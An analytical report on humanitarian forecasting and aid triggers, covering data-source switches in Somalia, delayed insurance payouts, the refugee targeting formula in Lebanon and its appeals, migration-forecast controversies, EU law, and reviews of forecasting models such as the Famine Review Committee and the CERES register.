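### Replacing one data source with another

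A trigger can also fail because its data stop arriving. Conditions in Somalia activated the Red Cross drought protocol in January 2025, just as the US aid freeze took FEWS NET offline. The protocol's partners had to consider using IPC projections instead.

Seyffer and colleagues found that, in some southern and central districts, FEWS NET classified 20–30% of projected months between 2017 and 2025 as Phase 4 or worse, while the IPC classified only 0–10% that way. Over nine years, 25% is about 27 months and 5% is about five. The same Phase 4 trigger would therefore have activated far less often with IPC data than with FEWS NET data.

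Both systems projected Phase 4 too often, so the IPC would not necessarily have missed most of the real emergencies. Switching to the IPC would have removed some false alarms and some correct warnings, and an agency that switched without checking would not know how many of each.

Anticipation Hub recommends testing and recalibrating a trigger before changing its source. One method is to find the IPC threshold that would have released aid as often as the old trigger did. The threshold could be the share of people in Phase 3 or worse instead of a district's overall phase. But two triggers can activate equally often in different years, and nine years of data contain few droughts to compare. Starting from the cost-loss rule is also better than copying the old frequency, which may have been too high.

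The new source may also be slower, since the IPC usually publishes only two analyses a year for Somalia. An agency can prepare for an interruption by calibrating a trigger on each source and stating in the protocol when it will switch. The partners in Somalia had to consider these questions after their trigger had activated.

### From payment to aid

Even when a trigger works, payment may be slow. ARC aims to pay within 30 days of a trigger. Ward and colleagues found that the median drought payment came 116 days after the end of the season, or about 70 days when they excluded the basis-risk cases. The main causes of delay were basis risk and the approval of each government's final spending plan.

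Hillier and colleagues found that in more than half of cases, aid distribution did not begin within the expected 120 days of the payout. Government officials first had to move funds between ministries, buy food and decide who should receive it.

Ward and colleagues studied five responses in detail, three to droughts and two to cyclones. Insurance money usually arrived earlier than other funding, but only one response was faster than usual for a comparable crisis. The faster response appears to have been the World Food Programme's cash transfers in Mauritania, which began before the season when food normally runs short. The programme had received its insurance money 122 days after the rains ended. Malawi's government received its money after 38 days in 2022, but its response was no faster than usual.

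A trigger that pays within a month is of limited use if the government or agency cannot spend the money quickly. Some agencies solve this by starting with their own funds and repaying themselves when the insurance money arrives. Speed also depends on the route the money takes. e-Pact heard that an earlier response in Mauritania was the country's fastest ever, possibly because the money went straight to the agency in charge instead of through the treasury. Registers of poor households can also save time, but they were out of date in two of the countries that Ward and colleagues studied.

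### Does early aid work better?

Early aid should help most if it arrives before families sell the animals or tools they need to earn a living. A family that sells its last cow to buy grain also loses the cow's milk and future calves, and aid that comes a month later doesn't bring them back. Ward and colleagues therefore judge timing by when families in each place usually begin such sales, not by the number of days since a forecast.

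In three of the four responses with accounts from recipients, aid came too late to prevent harmful ways of coping. Families had already cut meals, borrowed money or sold livestock. The aid still helped them eat while it lasted. Recipients of the Mauritanian cash transfers said the money had come just in time. These accounts fit the theory behind early aid, but they come mainly from interviews and group discussions and can't show what would have happened to the same families without early aid.

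Ward and colleagues also report that pilots of anticipatory action have produced better results than later aid. They cite, among other evidence, work by Pople and colleagues (2021) on cash sent ahead of floods in Bangladesh. But they warn that such evaluations have been few and small, and have rarely used random assignment or a close substitute. Floods also differ from droughts, because a flood forecast covers days and the damage is soon visible, while a drought forecast covers months, which leaves more time for the forecast to go wrong and for other aid to arrive.

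An agency could get better evidence by randomising the order of payments. If it can reach only half of the eligible villages in the first month, it could draw lots to decide which go first, then compare livestock sales and meals between the two groups a few months later. This would measure the benefit of paying early rather than late, which an agency with limited funds needs to know. The lottery would be hard to justify if the agency had enough money and staff to reach every village at once.

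Somalia first activated its national preparedness plan in February 2026, about two months after the national statistics bureau's December update. The activation could provide evidence on a larger scale. According to the World Bank, a $35 million grant and €63 million from the European Union added to the $50 million for early response. FAO, the World Food Programme and other partners aimed to protect 1.8 million children at risk of acute malnutrition.

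The response was much faster than in 2011, at least in committing money. The drought still worsened over the following months, but conditions might have become even worse without the early money. To judge whether it helped, evaluators would need to know when families received the aid and whether they had already sold their animals.

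## Who answers when aid follows a model?

People who miss out on aid because of a model's mistake can rarely hold anyone to account. Several organisations usually share the decision, UN agencies are immune from lawsuits, and district residents have no formal way to appeal against a forecast. The best-documented case is in Lebanon, where UN agencies use a formula to choose which Syrian refugees receive cash. For several years refugees could appeal against its results, but in the summer of 2026 they could not. Another problem is that governments can use displacement forecasts to keep people out.

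### How responsibility gets divided

Suppose a fund sends cash to every district whose forecast risk of a crisis is at least 40%. One district's forecast is 35%, so it gets no cash, and its people run out of food. The model had used a grain price from four months earlier. With the current price, the forecast would have been 45%.

| Party | What it decided | Whom it can blame |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics office | Where and how often to collect prices | The donor that cut its funding |
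| Modellers | Which data and method to use | The statistics office for the old price, or the agency for relying on one number |
| Aid agency | The 40% threshold | The modellers for the forecast, or the donor for a fund too small to allow a lower threshold |
| Donor | The size of the fund | The agency for how it divided the money |
| Government | Where surveyors could go | The agency for trusting a model over local officials |

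The district's residents had no part in the decisions. Each of the other parties has a reasonable argument, because the district would have received its cash with a newer price or a threshold of 30%, and a larger fund might have allowed that lower threshold. Political theorists call this difficulty in assigning responsibility the problem of many hands.

Modellers can defend themselves most easily when they present a forecast as advice. Kbah and Gralla (2023), in *Understanding Enablers and Barriers for Deploying AI/ML in Humanitarian Organizations*, found that the Danish Refugee Council offered its Foresight model as an extra source of information, not a replacement for human decisions, and that this helped people accept it. This is sensible given Foresight's record, but it leaves responsibility with decision-makers who may be unable to check the forecast.

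A fairer division would hold each party responsible for what only it could have changed. The modellers should answer for using an old price without saying so, because nobody else would have noticed. The agency should answer for where it set the threshold, and the donor for districts that qualify for aid but that the fund can't afford to help. The parties could write these duties into the plan before the season starts.

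### The formula for Syrian refugees in Lebanon

Agencies use forecasts like the one in this example to divide aid between areas. Other formulas rank households, usually by estimating how poor each one is now. An aid worker can check a household's estimate by visiting, but nobody can be sure a forecast is wrong until the forecast period arrives. A wrong forecast also affects a whole district rather than one family.

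UNHCR and the World Food Programme (WFP) have ranked Syrian households in Lebanon by formula since 2016. Before that, they sent staff door to door, which was expensive and missed up to 30% of refugees. In *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (2020), Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues describe the 2018 formula, which they developed to direct more than $380 million of aid a year. Three of them worked for UNHCR.

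They took the monthly spending per person, *y*, of 4,364 households from a survey and matched it to UNHCR's registration records. The records supplied the inputs, *x*, such as family size, ages, education, disabilities and district. The formula is

log(*y*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *bₖxₖ*

An algorithm called the lasso chose the weights, *b*, that best fitted the survey while limiting their total size, which set many of them to zero. The agencies could then estimate the spending of every registered family without visiting it. A family counted as severely vulnerable if its estimated spending was below $87 per person a month, the Lebanese government's estimate of what survival costs.

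| Method | Households below $87 that it missed | Selected households that were above $87 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso with registration records | 26.7% | 30.9% |
| Random forest with registration records | 23.1% | 39.1% |
| Lasso with a short survey of every household | 24.3% | 28.6% |

About half of the refugees were below the line. In a group of 1,000 households, the formula would select about 530, including 366 of the 500 poor ones, and miss the other 134. Choosing 530 households at random would reach about 265 poor ones, so the formula is clearly useful, but it misses roughly a fifth to a quarter of the poorest tenth. It was about as accurate on 521 households that the agencies surveyed after the researchers had finalized the weights.

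Some groups were more likely to be missed than others. *Evaluation of the UNHCR/WFP Joint Action for Multipurpose Cash Assistance in Lebanon* (O'Callaghan, Trembley and colleagues, 2023) reports that past versions of the formula underestimated the poverty of small families, elderly people and the urban poor. Families who borrowed money to eat also looked better off than they were, because the formula estimates spending, whatever its source. The registration records were often old. One interviewee said only 58% of them were valid in 2022, although UNHCR said its consultants had found no substantial risk from this.

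Lack of money excluded more families than the formula's errors did. Smith (2019) reports in *Accountability to Affected Populations (AAP) Cash Assistance in Lebanon* that funding in 2019 covered general-purpose cash for fewer than a third of the households rated severely vulnerable. Lebanon's economy then collapsed, and by 2021 almost 90% of refugees were below the survival line. By then, agencies were using the formula to choose between families with nearly identical scores. O'Callaghan and colleagues found that a difference of a few per cent could decide whether a family received full support or only food aid.

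### What the agencies told refugees

The agencies sent each family a text message with the result but not the reasons. Smith reports that the agencies feared families would make false claims or take extreme steps to qualify, such as having more children. O'Callaghan and colleagues doubt that this much secrecy was necessary, because UNHCR can check any change to its own records. However, it can't easily detect a change that a family chooses not to report, such as a recovery from illness.

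The secrecy also affected people who might have caught mistakes. UNHCR staff told the evaluators that they couldn't see whether the inputs made sense, and one partner charity said it couldn't report families that the formula had wrongly included. A group of charities called CAMEALEON monitored WFP's cash programme from outside, but *Independent Evaluation of CAMEALEON* notes that the group's remit did not cover UNHCR and that WFP had to sign off on its research.

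Survey results differ on how fair refugees thought the system was. Smith cites a survey in which 73% of Syrian and Palestinian refugees had a negative view of how fairly agencies chose recipients, though it covered all aid in Lebanon. The consultancy that maintains the formula found that only about 20% thought the selection unfair and 50% thought it quite fair. In *The hidden costs of opaque targeting*, de Soye and Saghir (2026) report that people in 12 discussion groups, both Syrian and Lebanese, described the selection as seemingly random or a matter of luck. They conclude that the formula's opacity was the main cause of misinformation about cash aid. Their publisher favours universal benefits, which would not need such a formula.

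### Could refugees appeal?

| Round | Appeals | Families added |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 67,500 | 2,740 |
| 2021 | 92,479 | about 10,000 |
| June–August 2026 | none allowed | – |

The 2018 figures come from UNHCR's *Outcome Monitoring Report* and count only families added to UNHCR's own programme. That year, a family could succeed only if the formula had already rated it severely vulnerable, so the process could help families left out for lack of funding but not those whose poverty the formula had underestimated. O'Callaghan and colleagues cite a review that concluded that adding 3,000 families to the original list would have been cheaper and fairer.

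From 2019 the agencies used appeals to look for the kinds of families that the formula tends to miss, such as elderly people without support and single mothers of children with special needs. By 2021 they had 19 profiles of such families. They also added some families who hadn't appealed, so at most about 11% of that year's appeals succeeded. The agencies didn't tell families the profiles, and those whose appeals failed got no reply.

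This was an improvement, but not a full appeal. Nobody examined whether a family's score was right, so a family that fitted none of the profiles would fail however poor it was. The agencies briefly tried visiting households that the formula was likely to have misjudged, but stopped because of the pandemic and the programme's growing scale.

WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026) tells refugees that they cannot appeal in the June–August round, because the round is short and the agencies have already used the whole budget to select as many families as possible. These are good reasons not to promise more places but weaker reasons not to correct mistakes, since a wrongly rejected family could at least go to the front of the queue if more money arrived.

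### What would an appeal by a district look like?

Residents of a district have no direct way to appeal a model's result. The closest equivalent is the IPC's external review of disputed Phase 4 classifications, which only organisations in the working group can request. Malawi's government got a drought model's result overturned in 2016, but only after months of dispute.

A workable process would need someone entitled to appeal, such as a mayor or a local charity, and an agency obliged to send a team within, say, two weeks. It would also need money set aside for successful appeals. The imaginary model from the start of this report missed 20 deteriorations among the 920 districts where it raised no alarm. If 10 of those 20 districts appealed, along with 45 of the other 900, the team would make 55 visits and find 10 deteriorations. If it instead visited 55 of the 920 districts at random, it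 would find about one.

This depends on districts rarely appealing when they don't need help, and the evidence from households is discouraging. In *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis*, Baliki, Cruz and colleagues (2026) studied WFP's 2024 decision to cut food aid for poor Lebanese families. They randomly assigned 58,501 households to four selection rules, each of which kept the 43% it ranked as most vulnerable. Among families who lost their aid, 62% appealed if the three other rules would have kept them, but 50% appealed even if no rule would have.

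If districts behaved the same way, the team would have to make about 460 visits to find 12 crises, hardly better than choosing at random. An agency could reduce the number of visits by asking for evidence with each appeal, such as current grain prices or clinic admissions. It would also have to look for crises in districts that haven't appealed, because a besieged district may have nobody able to send the form.

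### When forecasts help to keep people out

A forecast that 20,000 people will reach a border next month helps an aid agency prepare shelters. It also helps a government that wants to send more patrols or close the crossing. *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in border and migration control* (2025) lists forecasting among the AI tools increasingly used in EU border management.

The best-known dispute concerns ITFLOWS, a project that received €5 million from the EU to forecast migration to Europe. Its software, EUMigraTool, combines an agent-based model with machine learning applied to television news, websites and social media, according to AlgorithmWatch's *ITFLOWS using machine learning and sentiment analysis*. The project's stated aim was to improve humanitarian support. *Developing AI predictive migration tools to enhance humanitarian support* (2024) argues that such tools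 can make decisions better informed and more empathetic.

Disclose's *Predicting migration flows with artificial intelligence* (2022) quotes two internal ethics reports, which warned that governments might use the data to create ghettos of migrants and that news of arrivals might increase hate speech. Frontex, the EU's border agency, supplied data and followed the project closely. Alexander Kjærum of the Danish Refugee Council, who helped write the main description of Foresight, sat on the project's board of users and feared that some governments would use the information "to throw up more barbed wire".

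In September 2022, Access Now's *Open letter to the ITFlows Consortium* called for an immediate halt to the tool, arguing that authorities would probably use it to block border crossings. The signatories also feared that the project would make this kind of forecasting seem legitimate.

ITFLOWS (2023) describes an independent ethics board that reviewed the project's work and helped assess the tool's impact. The coordinator told Disclose that nobody would misuse the software and that it would help countries allocate resources for new arrivals. The project said the two ethics reports were only drafts. The Italian Red Cross, a partner, said the grant agreement named Frontex as a source of open data, not as a user.

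Neither the letter nor the investigation shows that a government has used EUMigraTool to stop anyone. But the safeguards mainly covered how the project built the tool, not how a government could use its forecasts. *Criticism over research EU Commission funds platform to predict migration flows* (2022) reports the charge that nothing in the tool prevented border authorities from using it. Alexandra Xanthaki, a member of the project's ethics board, complained in 2021 that the technical team was ignoring the board's work on human rights.

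Developers could share forecasts only with organisations that receive and house migrants. This would help little where one ministry runs both the reception centres and the border police. Border closures would also reduce arrivals, so a model refitted to the new arrival figures would produce lower forecasts. An aid agency might then conclude that fewer people needed to flee, when they were trapped.

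### What the law requires

The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946) gives the UN "immunity from every form of legal process" unless it waives that immunity. UNHCR and WFP are part of the UN system, so a refugee can't sue them over a wrong score. The convention also requires the UN to provide a way of settling private disputes, but the UN reads this narrowly. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims because that would mean reviewing political and policy matters. A US appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. The UN would probably respond the same way to a dispute about how it distributes aid.

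UNHCR's data protection policy, which it adopted in 2015 and broadened in 2022, lets refugees ask to see and correct their personal data. This matters in Lebanon, where an unrecorded disability can change a family's score. But a corrected record doesn't show how the formula weighted the disability. The UN's common principles on personal data (2018) require transparency only "as appropriate and whenever possible", and no outside regulator enforces them.

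People in the EU have stronger rights. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's 2024 AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and it entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. A European welfare office might therefore have to explain a formula like the one in Lebanon, though such a simple formula may not count as AI.

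The AI Act gives much less protection against migration forecasts:

| Stage | Treatment of forecasts of migration flows |
|---|---|
| European Commission's proposal, 2021 | Not on the high-risk list |
| European Parliament's position, June 2023 | High-risk |
| Final law, 2024 | Not on the high-risk list |
| Commission's proposed amendments, November 2025 | Still not on the list; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 at the latest |

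According to Fair Trials, campaigners and several members of the European Parliament had wanted an outright ban on predictive systems, including in migration. The milder high-risk label would have required developers to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. The final law does apply that label to systems that assess the risk posed by a particular person at the border. A forecast of total arrivals does not assess individuals, but a government that closes a route because of it affects everyone who needed that route.

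### Is a published rule more accountable than discretion?

A rule treats families with the same records the same way, so a local official can't quietly favour a relative. Its mistakes are also measurable. Because the formula gives a definite answer for each household, Altındağ and colleagues could report that it missed 26.7% of poor households. Nobody can calculate such a figure for officials who decide case by case and keep no record of their reasons.

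The opposite argument is that a rule lets agencies hide a political choice behind arithmetic, and the evidence from Lebanon supports it. O'Callaghan and colleagues report that the agencies tried to explain to refugees that a computer made the decisions, with no human element. But people chose to rank families by spending rather than hunger or debt. They also chose a method that missed more poor families than the random forest but gave less aid to families above the line.

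The trial by Baliki and colleagues shows how much such choices matter. Three of its four rules used a statistical formula to predict spending, food consumption or a broader measure of food insecurity, and the fourth gave points for signs of vulnerability. For 61% of households, the choice of rule decided whether they would keep their aid. Yet average hunger and well-being were similar under all four rules. Because the choice mainly determined which families went without aid, we can't tell from the averages which rule was right.

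A simpler rule is easier to explain but may be less fair. The points system cut off more families with few possessions than the statistical formulas did, and more of the families it rejected filed appeals. This is evidence against that points system more than against simple rules in general.

The agencies in Lebanon never published their formula, so its unpopularity is weak evidence of how people would react to a published one. Publishing every weight might encourage some families to give false information. But the agencies could publish which measure of poverty they used and why, how often the formula missed elderly people or small families, who set the cut-off, and how much money it would take to help everyone below it. None of this would help a family cheat, and it would show refugees which decisions people had made and whom to ask about them.

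## Which checks on forecasting models have helped?

Outside reviewers have found serious faults in forecasting models, but agencies don't have to fix them. The Famine Review Committee has more power, because nobody in the IPC can publish a famine finding without its review. Comparing old forecasts with later events takes few resources and has exposed some of the largest failures. Many specialists want analysts to approve every forecast. Evidence from other fields suggests that this sometimes improves forecasts and sometimes makes them worse.

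### The UN's reviews of models

The Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN's humanitarian office, released a peer review process for predictive models in September 2019 and tried it on two of them. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *An Updated Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics* explains that this first version concentrated on technical documents and risked overlooking questions that matter to decision-makers. The revised process has five steps:

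1. The model's owner submits a "model card" that describes its purpose, data and test results.
2. A technical expert assesses its strengths and weaknesses.
3. The owner submits a plan showing what the model's forecasts will set in motion.
4. An ethics expert works out how the model could fail and whom each failure would hurt. Poirier, in *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, describes a starting list of 17 possible issues.
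5. The Centre publishes a final report.

The fourth step depends on the third, because judging the harm of a false alarm requires knowing what it would trigger. Foresight, the Danish Refugee Council's displacement model, had no settled use in 2020, so the Centre for Humanitarian Data stopped after the first two steps.

At least 11 models have reached the final report. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Articles Posted by Predictive Analytics Team* lists reports on drought triggers in Burkina Faso, Chad and Niger, flood triggers in Bangladesh and Nepal, the INFORM Risk Index and a displacement monitor. The Centre had earlier reported on a typhoon model and on Cider, software that estimates individual and household poverty from mobile phone data. The Centre's *Model Report* covers CAST, ACLED's conflict forecasting system, and another report covers a model of population movements. None of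 these models forecasts hunger phases.

The CAST report is the newest, and the Centre for Humanitarian Data dates it September 2024. The Centre still invites agencies to submit models and experts to volunteer as reviewers on its *Data Science* page, but the page is undated, so it is hard to tell whether reviews are continuing.

### What the reviewers found

Three of the reports show what this kind of check can catch. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Report* (2022) on the typhoon model covers a system that the Netherlands Red Cross's data team built to predict how many houses a storm will badly damage. The UN's office in the Philippines used it to start a response before landfall. The Centre's *Model Reports* on Burkina Faso (2022) and Niger (2023) cover triggers that release money when forecasts show a high risk of drought.

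| Model | Review period | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Typhoon damage, Philippines | September 2021–July 2022 | Did not predict an extreme event until hours before Typhoon Goni landed in 2020 |
| Drought trigger, Burkina Faso | May–December 2022 | No way for a person to stop a release, and no analysis of possible harm |
| Drought trigger, Niger | May 2022–January 2023 | Forecasts had little or even negative correlation with rainfall in the north |

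The typhoon model was also late in 2019, when it reached its trigger only 12 hours before Typhoon Phanfone made landfall, leaving no time to plan aid. The ethics reviewer recommended that the agency prepare for model failures. But the report contradicts itself on the most important weakness. It first says that the model predicts very high damage poorly, then that it "does perform well" in high-damage storms, probably because someone left out the word "not".

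In Niger, a negative correlation suggests that seasons forecast to be dry tended to be wetter. The weak correlation that the reviewer found in Maradi, a farming region in the south, may matter more because northern Niger is mostly desert. A second part of the trigger provides a useful safeguard by measuring the rain that has already fallen. If the forecast misses a drought, this part can still release money up to a month into the rainy season.

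The UN humanitarian office designed the Burkina Faso trigger to rely on rainfall forecasts alone, although conflict and food prices also cause hunger there. An evaluation of the office's Ethiopian scheme had already recommended giving people a way to stop a release of funds, but the office, which runs the reviews, apparently had not applied that lesson to the Burkina Faso trigger.

### Why good reviews may change little

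These reviews took seven to ten months. The typhoon plan was for 2021–22 and the Burkina Faso plan for 2021, so both reviews ended after the plans had begun. The reviews could improve later versions but came too late to protect people from faults in the first.

The non-profit Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023), which describes the organisation's workshops with the Centre, identifies other weaknesses. Reviewers volunteer in their spare time and depend on documents from the model's owner, who may leave out unflattering information. Owners don't have to make any changes, and reviewers often don't learn whether anyone used their advice. The workshops also produced sensible proposals to review models during development and to treat the use of unreviewed models as irresponsible.

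Since 2020, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund has released over $100 million on triggers that the Centre and other parts of the humanitarian office developed. The fund could give the reviews more force by refusing to commit money to a trigger until its designers had answered each of the reviewers' recommendations in writing. The designers could still reject bad advice, but they would have to explain why.

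### The Famine Review Committee

The Famine Review Committee checks a finding about a particular place, not a method. According to the IPC, a review can begin in four ways:

- A country's working group finds Famine in at least one area.
- The group cannot agree on whether there is a Famine.
- The IPC's global support unit is concerned about famine conditions.
- One of the IPC's global partners formally requests a review.

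The last two matter because a committee that examined only positive findings could stop false alarms but could not discover a famine that local analysts had missed. A review still depends on someone noticing the danger and asking for it.

The IPC Famine Review Committee examines the evidence on food, malnutrition and deaths, and judges how reliable it is. It can also question the analysts. In its *Conclusions and Recommendations for Pibor County* (2020), which covers part of South Sudan, the committee thanks the working group for additional information and clarification. According to FEWS NET, the committee sends its conclusions to the working group after its review, and the group can adjust the final analysis before both reports are published.

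The best-documented case in which the IPC Famine Review Committee withheld its approval is FEWS NET's 2024 analysis of northern Gaza, which had left out commercial food. The committee explained that the evidence was uncertain and conflicting (IPC Famine Review Committee, 2024). It also questioned how much food energy FEWS NET had assigned to different kinds of delivery. The committee caught these substantial problems before anyone could announce a famine based on the analysis.

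The committee has also approved findings. In late June, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2024) accepted as plausible another team's classification of all of Gaza as Emergency. The Food Security Portal's *Famine Plausible in Parts of Sudan, According to IPC Famine Review Committee* reports that the committee reviewed analyses of Sudan by FEWS NET and the national working group and concluded that famine was plausible in parts of North Darfur.

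A few cases don't show how often the committee changes a finding. World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2025) lists the cases it considered between 2014 and 2024, along with Somalia in 2011. The entries for Somalia, and for South Sudan from February 2016 to May 2017, give these designations:

| Designation | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Famine | 2 |
| Risk of Famine | 3 |
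| Projection | 1 |
| Some people in Phase 5, but no area-wide Famine | 1 |

The IPC Famine Review Committee clearly does not classify every suspected famine as Famine. But the list doesn't include the analysts' original findings, so it can't be used to calculate how often the committee overruled them. Even that rate would not show who was right. To determine that, researchers would need surveys of deaths, like the one the committee requested in northern Gaza.

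### Does the committee take too long?

A famine review usually takes two to three weeks, much less time than a UN review of a model takes. Collecting the evidence also takes time. The committee published its conclusion about Gaza in April 2024 on 4 June, five weeks after the month ended.

The delay could matter a great deal in a real famine. In an area with 300,000 people, the Famine threshold for deaths means that a three-week review would cover at least

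300,000 × (2 / 10,000) × 21 = 1,260 deaths

The review leads to deaths only if donors wait for it, as many did in Somalia in 2011. A famine classification triggers no formal response, as Dawn notes in an article that also mentions criticism of the IPC as too slow, so donors can send food while the experts deliberate. They could release emergency aid when a review begins and use the result to decide how much more to send.

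### Keeping old forecasts public

Forecasters can also let other people check their past forecasts. FEWS NET left its old projections online, so Bertetti and colleagues could test them against simple baselines. The Danish Refugee Council's published forecasts show that its model predicted almost none of the rise in displacement from Sudan in 2023. Keeping such an archive costs almost nothing, but somebody has to score the forecasts, often years later.

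*CERES*, an automated hunger forecasting system that appeared in March 2026, is designed to give every forecast a date and a unique code and store it in a public ledger with a history of changes. After 90 days, the program compares the forecast with the IPC's classification and calculates a Brier score. The developer chose the measures in advance and promised never to remove a forecast, so he can't quietly select flattering results.

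The developer, Tom Danny Pedersen, founded the company that sells subscriptions to CERES, although anyone can see the forecasts for free. He also set the model's weights by hand, guided by published research and 87 past cases. The chance of Phase 3 or worse is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*))

where *L* is a weighted sum of indicators. For a country now in Phase 3, with a middling score for overall stress and no other warning signs, the published weights give

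*L* = −2.10 + 5.80 × 0.45 + 2.40 × 0.50 = 1.71, so *p* ≈ 85%

Nobody yet knows whether about 85% of the countries given an 85% chance of crisis will be in crisis 90 days later. Pedersen acknowledges this and calls calibration a goal. A public register is the right way to check.

An outside reviewer might still have caught faults that a register would not reveal. The paper describes a rule that limits the chance of Phase 4 or worse to 70% of the chance of Phase 3 or worse. Yet for Somalia in 2011 it gives a 74.3% chance of Phase 4 or worse and a 96.1% chance of Phase 3 or worse, which makes the first 77% of the second. Either the program doesn't apply the rule or the published figures come from another version.

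### What a register can miss

The planned scoring of CERES has weaknesses too. Its main measure of skill compares the model with a forecaster who gives every country the same historical chance of crisis. The no-change forecast is a much harder test. In the four past crises that Pedersen examined, a version of it had a Brier score of 0.049. The paper gives the historical-chance forecast, 65% for every country, a score of 0.2275. But all four cases were crises, so the correct figure is

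(1 − 0.65)² = 0.1225

Even with this correction, the no-change forecast would have a skill of 1 − 0.049 / 0.1225, or 60%, so CERES could score well without predicting any changes. Because the forecasts are public, others can run the harder test.

The planned samples would also give only limited evidence of the system's accuracy. Pedersen intended to publish the first scores after 100 forecasts. The system makes weekly forecasts for 43 countries, so it would reach 100 in three weeks, and most would be repeated forecasts for the same countries. The plan requires only 30 of the most serious alerts to calculate their precision. Even if those alerts were independent, a measured precision of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

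The scoring rule also has a problem when assessments are missing. It counts a crisis if the IPC reports Phase 3 or worse within 30 days of the forecast's target date, and no crisis otherwise. Taken literally, the rule would count a country as free of crisis if war prevented any new assessment there, and the model would lose points for a correct warning. Scorers should leave such forecasts unscored and publish how many there are.

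Pedersen promised the first scores for June 2026 and results for the most serious alerts by September. It is unclear whether they appeared on schedule. He expected a full test of calibration to take 12 to 24 months.

ACLED publishes accuracy figures alongside its weekly conflict forecasts. ACLED's *CAST monthly results* puts the forecasts and observed events that an independent evaluator needs in one file, but the page is marked as restricted. People trust a register more when outsiders can repeat the accuracy calculation.

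### Should analysts have the last word?

In August 2026, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Nature Food* that every published forecast needs an analyst's review. They recommend machine learning for forecasts that use plentiful data, such as satellite images and climate models. Where data are irregular, they would use it to collect and organise information, and leave the interpretation to people. They also want independent auditors to accredit models and developers to keep a record of each version, according to WorldPop's *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security*.

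The commentary by Anderson and colleagues has 15 authors, several of whom have a stake in systems that combine models with experts. Dave English and Tim Hoffine work for FEWS NET, which relies on analysts. But the group also includes Mélissande Machefer and Yanyan Liu, who lead work on hunger models, and Clionadh Raleigh of ACLED, which runs CAST, so the commentary is more than a defense of analysts' jobs.

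One of their best arguments is that an analyst who knows the area may notice if armed groups deliberately alter the data during a war. Hoffine says in Button's article that a system that depends on one source will break if that source disappears, while people can look for other evidence.

The argument from accountability is less conclusive. FEWS NET's analysts can explain why they made an assumption, which helps others challenge it. But a well-explained forecast can still be wrong, as the analysts' overestimates during the pandemic showed.

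### Do people improve a model's forecasts?

A fair test of analysts' adjustments would compare the model's forecast, the analyst's revised version and the outcome. FEWS NET's record allows a rough version of this test, because its analysts start from current conditions and decide where to expect change. A no-change forecast can therefore stand in for the model's. Compared with that forecast, the analysts' adjustments raised accuracy from 76% to 78% overall, though many individual adjustments must have been wrong.

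Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied the question more directly in business, examining more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose staff could change a computer's figures. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy, perhaps because people made large changes when they had important information and small ones out of habit. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

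Hunger analysts have different incentives from sales staff, but the lesson about small changes may still apply to them. Analysts should probably overrule a model when they have information it lacks, such as news that a border has just closed, but they should probably not raise a risk from 40% to 45% on a feeling alone.

People can also trust a model too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%. Having an analyst approve a model's forecast may therefore be a much weaker check than it seems. One remedy is to have analysts write down their own forecast before they see the model's.

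Agencies could measure the value of analysts' changes to model forecasts by keeping both versions. Suppose a model gives a district a 30% risk of crisis and an analyst raises it to 60%. If a crisis follows, the Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.16. If not, it worsens from 0.09 to 0.36. The change improves the average score only if crises follow in more than 45% of such cases. After a few hundred changes, an agency would know which reasons for overruling the model tend to improve forecasts. FEWS NET is already building a database of its assumptions, which could support such a test.

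In a review of conflict models, the Centre for Humanitarian Data (2022) suggested using human judgement in another way, by exploring forecasts from prediction markets, where people bet on events, or from "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records. These forecasters would at least have measured track records, but even skilled people cannot predict everything. Raleigh (2025), in *The Raleigh Report*, separates short-term warnings, which ACLED produces, from attempts to predict new wars years ahead, and argues that nobody has predicted anything surprising about conflict through such long-range attempts.

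A power to overrule a trigger and stop a release of money, as the Burkina Faso reviewer recommended, can prevent a false alarm but does not help with a missed crisis like Typhoon Goni. It also brings back the official discretion that triggers are meant to limit. A safer arrangement would let a small group of experts release some money when the model has plainly missed something, and require strong evidence to block a release that the model has triggered.

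### Are some decisions unsuited to prediction?

Anyone relying on these checks assumes that a good enough forecast would be a proper basis for the decision. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) challenge that assumption in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They object to basing decisions about individuals on machine-learning predictions of their futures, for example by detaining defendants who seem likely to reoffend. They found the same set of problems in all eight of the important uses they studied. Better design could not easily remove these problems, so they argue that developers should have to show that such a system is justified.

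Their objections apply unevenly to forecasts about districts:

| Objection | Does it apply to districts? |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Yes, because aid may not help most where the risk is highest |
| The outcome in the data may not be the one that matters | Yes, because many models predict analysts' classifications |
| The model may face conditions unlike those in its data | Yes, especially when a crisis begins |
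| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Strongly for new crises, less for continuing ones |
| Accuracy may differ between groups | Yes, particularly between surveyed and unsurveyed places |
| People cannot effectively contest the result | Yes, because residents have no direct appeal |
| People may change their behaviour to suit the model | Less, although governments can withhold or alter data |

A district forecast predicts a total rather than what a particular person will do or suffer, and a total is easier to predict than each individual outcome. Suppose that each of 10,000 households has an independent 30% chance of running out of food. Nobody can tell which households will run out, but the share that does will almost certainly be between 29% and 31%.

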